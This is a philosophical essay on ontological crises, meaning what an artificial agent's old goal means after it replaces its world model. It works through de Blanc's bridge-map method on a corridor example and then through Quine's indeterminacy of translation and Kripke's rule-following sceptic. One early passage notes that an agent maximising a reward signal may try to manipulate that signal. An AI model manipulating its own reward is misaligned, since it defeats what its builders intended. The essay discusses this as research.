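# Indeterminacy in One's Own Language and the Content of an Agent's Past Goals

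## The question, with a small example

An agent has an ontological crisis when its goals refer to a picture of the world that it has since given up. The expression comes from work on artificial agents, but people have such crises too. One example, from the rationality and artificial intelligence discussion site LessWrong, is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that earlier aims have become obsolete, perhaps even nonsense. Such an agent has to work out what to do next. It also faces a question about meaning, which is whether its old goal already applied, in one way rather than another, to situations that only the new picture reveals.

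The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) argued that no translation of a foreign language is uniquely correct, and that the same holds for one's own language. If he was right, an agent that rereads its earlier goal may be translating it, with no original meaning to get right or wrong.

An agent's ontology is the set of states or things it uses to model the world. Its utility function gives each state in that ontology a number for how good the state is. The agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to states with high numbers. The problem arises because a utility function over the states of one ontology gives no numbers to the states of another.

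In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers the problem for programmers, who can write a utility function by hand only over states they understand. An agent limited to those states would be weak, so a capable agent will start with its makers' ontology and later improve or replace it. De Blanc imagined an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its ontology at all, so it no longer has an obvious way to tell how good a given state is.

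One could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's theory changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes this approach and maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders care about what the agent does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

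### A corridor that turns out longer

De Blanc worked with a simple kind of ontology, the finite state model, which has a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent performs an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensory signal with probabilities that depend only on the new state. One table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of signal probabilities describe the model completely.

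Write O₀ for the old ontology, O₁ for the new one and U for the utility function on O₀. De Blanc's proposal is to find a bridge map φ, a function from the states of O₁ back to those of O₀, and to let the new utility function be U∘φ. To value a new state, the agent finds the old state to which φ sends it and uses the old state's number. In general φ sends a new state s to a probability distribution over old states r, and the value of s is the average of their values:

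(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r)

Later work has used maps of a similar form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for instance, defines a "linear ontology translation", a linear function that maps the features of one belief model to those of another.

There are many functions from O₁ to O₀, so the result depends on which one the agent uses. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to doing so. He expected a near match because both ontologies model the same reality.

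To turn this into a calculation, De Blanc added a second map, from old states to new ones, and looked for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other with the least error. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back, the outcome should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold for every action and with the models exchanged. The two models should also predict the same sensory signals for a state and its translation. De Blanc measured each disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two are identical. He then minimised the sum of the divergences. He called the method ad hoc and warned that it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

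De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step against an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. He added that, at a stretch, it might stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. That square is as far from the left end as the old goal was. Any other solution seemed counterintuitive to him.

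He searched for φ by hill-climbing, starting from random maps and making small changes that improved them until no such change was left. The search stopped at several different maps, and he published the best result of ten runs. That map sends new squares 1 and 2 to old squares 1 and 2, and new squares 4 and 5 to old squares 3 and 4. New square 3 goes to old square 2 with probability 0.503 and to old square 3 with probability 0.496. For the goal of standing at the right end, U∘φ gives 1 to the last square of the long corridor and 0 to the rest, as intuition suggests.

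In a variation that is not de Blanc's own, the old goal is "stand in the third square" and everything else stays the same. U gives 1 to that square and 0 to the other three. In the corridor of four, the third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the corridor of five, the first description fits square 3 and the second fits square 4. With de Blanc's published φ, the five new squares get the values (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so an agent that adopted them would walk to square 4. The word "third" may favour square 3 only if we count from the left. The agent has only U's four values, and de Blanc's requirement about labels rules out relying on how we count the squares.

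The figure 0.496 comes from the shape of the corridor and is not a degree of confidence that the goal meant square 3. New square 3 is a middle square, two steps from either end. The old corridor had no middle square, so new square 3 can be matched with either the old second square or the old third. The two resulting maps are mirror images, and since a corridor has the same structure from either end, a criterion based only on structure must rate them equally. De Blanc's φ divides new square 3 almost equally between the two old squares.

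| Bridge map | Old squares for new squares 1 to 5 | Values of new squares 1 to 5 when the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|
| de Blanc's φ | 1, 2, (2 or 3), 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Middle square counts as the old third | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Middle square counts as the old second | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Same distance from the left end | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
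| Same distance from the right end | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

De Blanc's criterion excludes the maps in the last two rows, because each leads to a confident false prediction about what the agent sees. Under the map that preserves distance from the left, for example, the agent should see the right end when it stands in square 4, but it does not. The criterion works least well in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc remarked that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but by his figures an agent that starts in new square 3 ends up, after both translations, with a probability of only 0.276 on square 3, against 0.360 on square 2 and 0.355 on square 4.

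Do the values (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) capture what the old goal meant, or does an agent that adopts them decide the matter for itself? One reason to think they capture it is that square 4 of the long corridor behaves much like the third square of the short one, since one step to the right brings the agent to the right-hand end. But the sum that de Blanc minimised compares movements and sensory signals and doesn't include U, so φ is the same whatever the agent wanted. Suppose that one programmer chose the third square because it was two steps from a door at the left end, and another chose it because it was one step from a window at the right end. Both would have written the utility function (0, 0, 1, 0), so the calculation takes no account of any difference between the two goals, and with this φ both agents would go to square 4.

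Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work, treats the question as one that calls for a decision. Its example is an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, which learns nuclear physics after its makers have defined carbon atoms as basic objects. It seems common sense to count a nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom. It is less clear whether carbon-14 should count, since it forms the same chemical bonds but has two more neutrons than carbon-12. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone may know all the relevant facts about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to settle how much to care about it, so whoever redefines the terms of a utility function "decides a value-laden question".

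I think that is right about what the agent has to do, but it does not settle what the old goal meant.

Realism about past goals is the view that some fact fixed what an agent's old goal meant in cases the agent had not foreseen. Even if realism is true, the agent may need judgement, including moral judgement, to find out what the goal meant in those cases.

### Heat, the third square and a god

How plausible realism looks depends on how much of the old picture survives in the new one. Suppose an agent wants to keep a room warm and thinks heat is a fluid that flows from hot bodies into cold ones. It then learns that no such fluid exists and that heat is the motion of molecules. Molecular motion does nearly everything the agent expected of the fluid, such as passing from hot bodies to cold ones and making thermometers rise. The old goal has one clear successor, and few people would hesitate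 to adopt it.

The third square has several successors. Squares 3 and 4 each keep only one of the two features that used to go together.

If an agent wanted to please a god and now believes that there is no god, nothing in its new picture of the world takes the god's place. A bridge map of de Blanc's kind would still assign values to the new states, because φ has to send every new state to some distribution over the old ones. It might send new states with kind people in them to old states in which people were kind and the god was pleased, so that kindness kept its value. The method cannot return the answer that the goal has lapsed, so the fact that a bridge map yields values is no evidence that the old goal applied to the new states.

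### Missing evidence and missing facts

An agent that cannot tell whether its old goal meant square 3 or square 4 may lack evidence, or there may be no fact for it to find. The first case is underdetermination, in which one hypothesis is true but the evidence does not show which. The second is indeterminacy, in which no fact makes one of several rival interpretations correct. Before the agent explored the corridor, its observations may have been consistent with either four squares or five. That was underdetermination, because the corridor had five squares all along and enough walking would show it. Walking does not help with the old goal, because the agent can know the corridor's length and its own position in it and still not know which square it must stand on to meet the goal.

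Quine's case for indeterminacy starts from a thought experiment he called radical translation. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating the language of an isolated people without interpreters or related languages to help him. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively translates this as "Rabbit". He tries the word on other occasions and notes when the speaker assents or dissents. Suppose the speaker assents whenever an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit". The term might still apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, because wherever one of these is present the others are too, and the linguist cannot point to one without pointing to the others. He could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he must first decide which local expression means "is the same as". If he instead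 translates that expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", the answers that seemed to show that gavagais are rabbits will show that they are rabbit stages. Quine called such choices analytical hypotheses. A full set of them yields a translation manual, a systematic pairing of the sentences of one language with those of another. He held that rival manuals could fit everything speakers say or are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. Between such manuals, he concluded, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

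Quine (1992) argued in *Pursuit of Truth* that dispositions to observable behaviour are all that a translation can be right or wrong about. Indeterminacy therefore does not come from human limitations or inaccessible facts, such as a fact about which manual is correct that the linguist can never discover. He contrasted this with theories of the world, where one is prepared to believe that reality goes beyond what people can discover. He accepted that his thesis follows from this behaviourism, and held that a student of language has no alternative to it. Anyone who thinks that speakers mean something beyond their dispositions will reject that premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Willard van Orman Quine*, he took the same view of beliefs. He thought that in some cases no test that anyone could have carried out would show whether a person holds a belief, and nothing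 in the person's nervous system would decide it either.

The rabbit example is milder than the thesis it made famous, as Quine pointed out in the later book. "Gavagai" has a firm translation as a whole sentence, and only the reference of the term inside it stays open. A linguist who decides it refers to rabbit stages will look for them in the same places as one who decides it refers to rabbits. Quine's more controversial claim is that rival manuals can conflict over whole sentences, and he admitted that nobody can give a real example because it would involve too much of a language. The third square resembles the rabbit example in one corridor and the conflict between manuals in the other. In the corridor of four, "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" fitted the same square, just as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" fit the same occasions, and nothing the agent did there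 favoured one description over the other. In the corridor of five, the agent would go to a different square depending on which description it followed.

The agent seems to have one advantage over the linguist, who studies strangers, because it is trying to understand its own goal. Quine, however, held that indeterminacy applies in principle to one's own language too.

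## Quine's argument that indeterminacy applies to one's own language

Quine extended his thesis to the speaker's own language in *Ontological Relativity*, lectures that he gave and published in 1968. The argument begins with a neighbour who speaks the same language. When he says "rabbit", an English speaker takes him to be talking about rabbits and hardly notices having interpreted anything. The speaker is using homophonic translation, which matches each of the neighbour's words with the same word in the speaker's own vocabulary. This works well because people learn a language by imitating and correcting one another. But it is only a habit, and speakers drop it when it would make a neighbour's words absurd. One of Quine's examples was the word "cool". Someone who hears a teenager call a hot curry cool takes the word to express approval, not to describe the curry's temperature.

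The neighbour's behaviour doesn't force his listeners to follow the rule elsewhere. Suppose he stands in the corridor of four squares and says "I am in the third square". A perverse translator could take "the third square" to refer to everything in the corridor except the third square, and "I am in" to mean "I am outside". The two changes cancel out, so the sentence is true on the same occasions as before. If the translator treats every other square in the same way, and adjusts "walk to", "see" and other expressions to match, nothing the neighbour says will be evidence against the translation. A rule that swaps each object for another like this is a proxy function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more sweeping proxy function of Quine's, which replaces each physical object with all of space and time outside it.

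It doesn't help to ask the neighbour whether he means the square itself or the rest of the corridor. He will answer "The square itself, of course", and the translator will reinterpret that answer along with everything else he says. The only difference from the foreign speaker's case is that the translator has chosen to give up the easy rule of translating the neighbour's words as the same words.

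Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. As Nimtz (2005) notes, Quine later thought "indeterminacy" would have been the better word, because he never claimed that the reference exists but is hidden. Nimtz adds that the thesis does not depend on words being vague or ambiguous. The agent's old goal of standing in the third square was not vague, because it gave a definite value to each of the four squares.

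Quine then applied the argument to the speaker's own words. He had concluded that no fact makes the usual translation of the neighbour's words correct and the perverse one wrong. If there were a fact that one's own words refer to the square and not to the rest of the corridor, there would be such a fact about the neighbour's words too, since he stands in the same relation to his words as anyone else does to theirs. So there is no such fact about one's own words either. Quine credited the American philosopher John Dewey with the idea behind this step, that nobody has a private language.

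Extending indeterminacy to one's own language depends on Quine's behaviourist premise about meaning. In *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (1987), he defended the premise by describing how people learn to speak. We observe and imitate how others talk, and they approve or correct us. As long as our remarks pass these checks, what goes on in our minds makes no difference to whether we have mastered the language. Quine admitted that a linguist translating an unknown language in the jungle has little to go on, but he argued that "the native speaker himself has had no other" basis. The American philosopher John Searle thought that the conclusion about one's own language refuted the premise, because people know from their own case what they mean.

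### Reference relative to a language

Quine saw that his view came close to absurdity. If there is no difference, even in one's own case, between referring to a rabbit and referring to a stage of a rabbit, there would seem to be no difference between rabbits and their stages. That would be absurd, because a rabbit lives for years and a stage of one may last only a moment. Lin (2000), in *蒯因的語意窘境* ("Quine's semantic quandary"), argues that the inscrutability of reference does lead to this result, using an argument that Quine sketched without clearly endorsing.

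Quine responded to this difficulty by comparing reference with position and velocity, which a body has only relative to a system of coordinates. In the same way, he held, a term refers to something only relative to a background language, the language in which one says what the words of another language refer to. An English speaker can use the words "rabbit", "stage", "same" and "different" to say that a rabbit is not one of its stages. But nobody can ask, apart from any language, whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages. Anyone who asks whether it really refers to rabbits can be asked "Rabbits in what sense?", and will have to answer in some language.

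That starts a regress, because the words of the background language refer to things only relative to a further language. Quine replied that coordinate systems have the same problem, since we need another system to say where the origin of one lies, and so on without end. In practice, he said, people end the regress of coordinate systems by pointing at something, and they end the regress of languages by accepting their mother tongue and "taking its words at face value".

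It is unclear how much determinacy this restores. One could read Quine as holding that reference is determinate in one's own language, so that one's own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits and indeterminacy affects only the words of others. Some of his later remarks support this reading. He wrote that there is no fact of the matter about how to interpret anyone's ontology, and then added "except ourselves". But one could also read him as saying only that speakers do not raise the question of reference about the language they are using. His comparison with pointing suggests this reading, since a surveyor who points at a post and measures everything from there has not discovered that the post is at absolute rest.

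George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, sharpens the problem by imagining Smith, an English speaker disposed to use the language exactly as Quine does. Quine will say that Smith's word "rabbit" could correctly be taken to refer to cabbages, given suitable changes to how the rest of Smith's words are interpreted. He must grant that Smith can say the same of him, and that they do not differ in behaviour or physiology. Yet he insists that his own word refers to rabbits and not to cabbages. If reference were a natural relation between words and things, as fatherhood is between a man and a child, Quine would be contradicting himself.

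George's solution is that Quine thought of reference differently. On this reading, to say that Smith's "rabbit" refers to rabbits is to say that a translation manual that fits all of Smith's observable behaviour matches his word with one's own word "rabbit". Once the translation manuals are known, there is no further question about what he really refers to. One's own present words need no translation. Any English speaker agrees at once that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, just as any English speaker agrees that "rabbits are herbivores" is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores. Quine called reference in the home language "unproblematic but trivial", and said that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are".

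On this account both readings are partly right. There is one correct answer in one's own language, but it is trivial and rules nothing out. Smith will say the same sentence about his own word with equal confidence. McGee (2005) takes a similar view in *Inscrutability and its Discontents*. He holds that the meaning of the word "refer" makes it true that I refer to rabbits when I use "rabbit", and that translation then extends reference to other languages. Ostien (1977), in *Beyond Truth and Reference*, was less satisfied with what remains of reference. He asked whether reference can still tell us how language relates to the world outside it if it is only a matter of modelling one theory in another. He suspected that truth and reference would not remain central notions in a properly scientific theory of language.

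George also separates two claims that Quine ran together. The first, that reference is relative, means that statements about what others refer to are statements about mappings. The second, that reference is indeterminate, means that more than one mapping is correct. Someone could accept the first and still think that there is always a single best mapping. George doubts that Quine had a good argument for the second. Quine's evidence for a translation manual consists of what speakers assent to and dissent from, and George argues that Quine never managed to explain what assent is. It cannot be silent agreement, because Quine allowed only evidence that others can observe. Quine once suggested that it is activity in the muscles, but nobody observes muscle fibres in an ordinary conversation.

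### Soames's objection

Soames (1999), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference*, thinks Quine's view has much worse consequences than George's account suggests. Soames believes, for instance, that his son Brian often referred affectionately to a pet rabbit called Bigwig, and he argues that if Quine is right, nobody can accept such beliefs as true. He takes Quine to hold that a claim is true only if the physical truths determine it, and that the physical truths do not determine whether anyone's words refer to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. It follows that no ordinary claim about reference is true. On the reading Soames finds most natural, Quine gives up reference in the ordinary sense altogether, and Soames argues that this position undermines itself.

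On George's account, the belief about Brian is safe because a good manual pairs Brian's word with "rabbit". Soames replies that when he says Maria's word refers to rabbits, he is saying nothing about himself or his language, so his claim is not about a mapping into his English. Maria's word could have referred to rabbits if Soames had never existed, and John could believe that it does without having any beliefs about how Soames talks.

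Soames also raises a more technical difficulty. If what a neighbour refers to depends on the manual one has adopted, then adopting a manual that pairs his "rabbit" with "prime number" makes it true that he refers to prime numbers. We could require the manual to fit his behaviour, but then adopting one that translates "rabbit" correctly and "dog" incorrectly makes it false that his word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Soames leaves open whether a follower of Quine could repair this. George's formulation seems to avoid the second problem because it requires only that some correct manual contain the pairing, whichever manual the listener uses. But it also makes it true that the neighbour refers to rabbit stages, and to anything else that a correct manual supplies.

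The objection about subject matter is harder to avoid. Quine could reply that he was replacing the ordinary notion of reference with a clearer one and didn't have to preserve what people mean by it. Soames foresees that the objection might not persuade a sceptic. But the replacement has a strange result for an agent's past goals. Suppose the agent now says that its goal had been to reach square 4 of the long corridor. If that is a claim about how its old words pair with its new ones, it depends on a language the agent did not speak when it had the goal. Most people would say that what the goal meant did not depend on whether the agent later learned about the fifth square.

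### From present words to past goals

A speaker can take words at face value only while still using them. McGee's sentence is in the present tense, and George shows what happens when a speaker interprets his present words instead of using them. He imagines Quine considering whether his own "rabbit" might refer to cabbages. To consider this seriously, Quine has to speak a language that can describe the possibility. The words he is interpreting then belong to another speaker, "the philosopher formerly known as 'Quine'". George was making a point about a thought experiment, but an ontological crisis actually puts an agent in this position, because the agent now describes the world in one language and has a goal stated in another.

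Most changes of mind are less drastic. Someone who reads last week's diary translates it homophonically and is right to, just as they would be with a neighbour's words. In the corridor, this rule doesn't determine which square the old goal refers to. Suppose the agent called the four squares A, B, C and D, and stated its goal of standing in the third square as "stand at C". While it believed there were four squares, it could simply walk to C. Now it believes there are five and needs another letter. It can keep A for the left end and put E after D, which makes C square 3, or keep D for the right end and put E before A, which makes C square 4. Either way, homophonic translation turns "stand at C" into "stand at C". The agent must decide how to extend its letters before it can use the rule, and that decision already determines which square it will stand in.

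The believer who has lost faith is in a different situation. "Please the god" still translates as "please the god", and an atheist understands the words as well as anyone. This agent can say exactly what it wanted but has no way to do it. Whether it should now care about kindness for its own sake is a real question, but not one about translation. In the heat example, the old word has a single natural successor, so even someone who thinks that statements about past goals are statements about mappings can say that one mapping is correct. As George's distinction allows, the old goal can be relative to translation without being indeterminate. Quine's argument therefore bears most directly on goals like the third square, whose terms have split into more than one successor.

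A realist about past goals may reply that "C" had a determinate reference while the agent was using it, and that the agent now only has to recover that reference. On George's account, it was determinate then only that "C" refers to C. The earlier agent could have said this with complete confidence without telling anyone which of five squares C is. To establish more, the realist needs a relation between the letter and one part of the actual corridor that held whether or not anyone ever translated the letter. Quine denied that any such relation exists. If Soames's objection succeeds, the realist has a reason to keep looking for one.

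Quine's proxy functions do not show that the old goal was indeterminate in any way that matters to the agent. Someone who takes "C" to mean everything except C, and "stand at" to mean "stand outside", will walk to the same square as everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Quine considered the proof of this harmless kind of indeterminacy trivial, but in some late works he called the indeterminacy of whole sentences a conjecture. The choice between squares 3 and 4 is of the second kind, so the case for indeterminacy here has to rest on the fact that one square in the corridor used to be both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end.

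### How much of a stranger is the past self?

The agent has more evidence than a linguist in the jungle. Its senses and ways of moving haven't changed, so it can start with what it used to expect to see. The new letter can go in five places, and each makes exactly one of the agent's old beliefs about the layout false.

| Letters for squares 1 to 5 | Old belief that comes out false | Square that is C |
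|---|---|---|
| E, A, B, C, D | A is at the left end | 4 |
| A, E, B, C, D | B is next to A | 4 |
| A, B, E, C, D | C is next to B | 4 |
| A, B, C, E, D | D is next to C | 3 |
| A, B, C, D, E | D is at the right end | 3 |

Translators' usual policy of avoiding ascribing silly beliefs does not help choose between the rows, because every row ascribes one mistake to the earlier self. But the agent can see the ends of the corridor, so keeping its old reports of what it saw at A and D true rules out the first and last rows. Only the middle row also preserves what the agent expected to see after a single step. On the fourth row, for example, the agent expected one step to the right of C to bring the right end into view, but it does not. This helps explain why de Blanc's calculation, which compared single steps and single signals, gave square 4 its full value.

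A shared body therefore narrows the choice a good deal, but it is less clear whether it shows that the old goal meant square 4. Over two steps the middle row fails as well, because the agent expected to see the right end after walking two squares to the right from B. To prefer this row, one has to give more weight to expectations about the next step than to expectations about longer walks, or to the distance from the left end. Quine thought that translators face such choices everywhere. In a passage that Bostrom (1995) quotes in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, he says that they must weigh strange beliefs against strange grammar, and that the values involved are incommensurable. Bostrom is less convinced, and thinks the translator should use all the available evidence to ascribe whatever beliefs it is psychologically plausible for the speaker to have.

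Memory can supply some of that evidence. Suppose the agent remembers choosing C because it was one step from the window at the right end. It still uses the words "window" and "step" as it did before, so it can take the memory at face value and go to square 4. If it remembers wanting to be two steps from the door at the left end, it should go to square 3. Quine need not object, since the earlier agent would have given the same reason if asked, and that is a disposition to behave. But this works only when the agent can state the memory in words that the crisis has not affected. If it remembers only that it wanted to stand at C, it is left with only the table.

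The agent might also ask what it would have done if someone had shown it the fifth square earlier. Saul Kripke's sceptic asks what could make a person's past use of "plus" mean addition, and denies that such dispositions could settle the question.

Bostrom would expect the remaining freedom to be small. He argued that indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees and described two ways to measure it. One is whether only the most theoretical sentences have rival translations or everyday ones do too. The other is how drastically we would have to change our notion of meaning to eliminate the rivalry. He believed, though he offered no proof, that the indeterminacy is "at worst of a modest degree" and most likely to arise in abstract subjects. If a minor repair is enough, such as treating some expression as ambiguous in a way nobody had noticed, he thought we might as well say that there was no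 indeterminacy and that we had been somewhat confused about meaning.

The corridor is a mild case by both measures. The agent can translate nearly everything it used to say about seeing and moving, and it could repair the rest by admitting that "C" had two senses that always went together. But the repair does not tell it which sense its goal had. An agent's goal may be among the few indeterminate sentences in an almost wholly determinate language, so a low overall degree of indeterminacy does not guarantee that the goal is determinate. An agent whose goal was the right end, as in de Blanc's original example, can still see that end and has no reason to doubt what it wanted.

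## Whether history, dispositions, stored code or simplicity fixed the old goal

Quine counted only observable behaviour as evidence about meaning, and a realist about past goals may blame his conclusion on that restriction. The fact that fixed the old goal might have been in the agent's thoughts or its program, where Quine's linguist could not look. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) imagined a sceptic who lets people look anywhere and argues that they will still find no fact that settles what someone meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented this as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

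### The sceptic's question

Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. The sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, given what she used to mean by "plus". Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5, and she says 125 only because she misunderstands her own earlier use of the word. The sceptic admits this idea is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, something about her past must make it false, and he asks her to identify it.

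He does not doubt her arithmetic or her memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he even grants her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could bear on the matter. He claims that if she still cannot name the fact that fixed what she meant, there is no such fact. His challenge is therefore about whether the fact exists, not how she could discover it. The fact must single out addition and exclude quus, and it must show why she ought to answer 125, not just that she will. Philosophers dispute the second requirement, but most accept the first.

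Kripke set "no behaviorist limitations" on the answer, so the woman may cite feelings, mental images or instructions in her head, none of which Quine would have accepted. Quine also began with a stranger and then turned to the speaker's own words, whereas Kripke's sceptic begins with the speaker's own past. The sceptic has to assume at first that she knows what she means now, because otherwise they could not state the question. He drops that assumption only at the end, when he concludes that if there was no fact about what she meant last year, there is none today.

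An agent after an ontological crisis is in much the same position as this woman. When it had only four letters for the squares of the corridor, its goal was "stand at C". Now it knows of a fifth square, which corresponds to the numbers above 57. Did anything about the earlier agent determine whether C meant the square two steps from the left end (square 3) or the square one step from the right end (square 4)?

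In Kripke's case, nearly everyone is certain that 125 is right, so a theory of meaning that cannot exclude quus looks defective. Nobody is as certain about squares 3 and 4, so a theory that leaves them tied may be correct. A tie would also do less damage than Kripke's sceptical argument, which threatens all of the agent's words at once. The agent could accept that nothing settled which square C was and still hold that "step", "left" and "right" meant what it thinks they meant.

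### What the agent did

Suppose that the agent made ten trips to C before it discovered the fifth square, each time starting at the left end and taking two steps to the right. All ten trips ended in square 3, which suggests that the agent meant square 3 by C. A sceptic can accept this record and still argue that C may have been the square one step from the right end, and that the agent missed it ten times. The agent would not have noticed the mistake, because it can see neither end from square 3 or square 4.

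The best argument that past use fixed the goal is that we should prefer an interpretation on which the agent succeeded ten times to one on which it failed ten times. This has some force, but it depends on where the agent happened to start. If it had made five trips from each end, five would have finished in square 3 and five in square 4, and it would have had five successes and five failures on either interpretation. If it had made no trips, its goal would have been the same, but there would be no successes or failures to count.

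The woman in Kripke's example cannot appeal to past successes, because addition and quus agree on every sum she has done. She might say that she always added two numbers by following an instruction to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic will ask how she knows that by "count" she meant counting and not "quounting", which agrees with counting for small heaps but differs for large ones. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he will ask the same question about that rule.

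An instruction would help the agent more than it helps her. The agent's program contained only "stand at C". If it had contained "two steps from the left end", those words would have settled the choice between squares 3 and 4. A sceptic could reopen that choice only by suggesting that "two" or "left" had always meant something peculiar, which would raise the general problem about every word.

### What the agent would have done

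A person is disposed to do many things she never does, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On the simplest dispositional theory, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for it. Before the sceptic came along, the woman had never added 68 and 57, but she would have said 125 if asked.

Besides complaining that dispositions show only what people would do and not what they should do, Kripke had two objections to the view that dispositions fix what someone means. First, dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that matches addition for all the numbers she could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets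 to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and has made a mistake, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and 28 is the correct answer.

Dispositionalists reply that the woman would give the sum of any two numbers if she had enough time, memory and attention. Kripke thought that this reply fails however those conditions are specified. If they mention only physical things, such as a brain with a great deal of extra matter, nobody knows what she would say, and she might go mad. If the conditions are that she has the means to carry out her intentions about "plus", then she will give the sum if she intended addition. But the sceptic asked what she intended, so the reply is circular.

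The philosopher Simon Blackburn defended the theory by pointing out that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that cannot occur. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although no glass would survive the journey. Paul Boghossian answered that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be the same sort of glass, whereas a person who could handle the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody thinks this shows that she now has the potential to be world champion.

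Jared Warren's 2020 version avoids imaginary brains. He says the woman means addition if, in normal situations, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases and her error rate tends to zero as she answers more questions. He defines a normal situation without mentioning meaning, as one where nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a woman who meant some other function and regularly got it wrong could have the same stable disposition. To exclude her, Warren would have to add that people mean addition in normal situations, which would make his account circular too.

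The first objection to dispositionalism has less force in the corridor case. The numbers are tiny, and anyone could have shown the earlier agent a fifth square, after which it would have gone somewhere. The second objection is harder to answer. If the agent had gone to square 4, it might have been applying its old goal, misapplying it or adopting a new one. Its choice might also have depended on how it learned of the fifth square. If it had explored from the left, it might have kept the letters A, B and C for the first three squares and gone to square 3, whereas if it had explored from the right, it might have gone to square 4.

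A dispositionalist can follow Warren and specify good conditions without mentioning what C meant. One might show the agent a plan of the whole corridor, give it time and ask it repeatedly. If it chose square 4 under every variation, that would be a definite fact about the earlier agent, and a more useful one than anything in its record of trips. A follower of Kripke would still ask what makes a stable answer correct. But if different variations led to different squares, dispositionalism would not settle which square was the goal, and the only way to settle it would be to favour the variation in which the agent applied its goal as it had meant it.

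If programmers have built in a method for handling such discoveries, the answer will be stable for a reason that has little to do with the goal. An agent that uses de Blanc's bridge map would go to square 4 however it learned of the fifth square, and whether its programmer had cared about the door on the left or the window on the right. A dispositionalist could say that the agent's goal was square 4 in both cases, because the method of revision was part of the agent from the start. This view is consistent, but it implies that the programmer who cared about the door was wrong about which goal she had given her agent.

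### What was in the program

An artificial agent seems to have something better than habits to appeal to, because its utility function is stored in memory. The utilities it assigns to squares A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Anyone can read these numbers, and they didn't change when the agent discovered the fifth square.

Kripke doubted that a machine's physical make-up settles even which function it computes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out his argument from the transcript of a lecture he gave in 1984. A machine that multiplies has limited storage and will wear out, so it will not give the product of every pair of numbers. Its outputs also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest. We cannot rule out nultiplication by saying that the machine would give the product if it never malfunctioned, because what counts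 as a malfunction depends on the program that the machine is supposed to run. A zero that would be a fault in a multiplying machine may be the correct output of a nultiplying one, so we have to know the program before we can identify the faults.

We normally know which program a machine runs because the people who built it had one in mind. Kripke asked about a machine that had fallen from the sky, and he thought that brains raise the same difficulty, since no human designed them. Evolution doesn't supply the missing intention either. Feser (2012) reports in *Kripke contra computationalism*, drawing on work by the philosopher Jeff Buechner, that any program natural selection might have given us has rivals with the same survival value.

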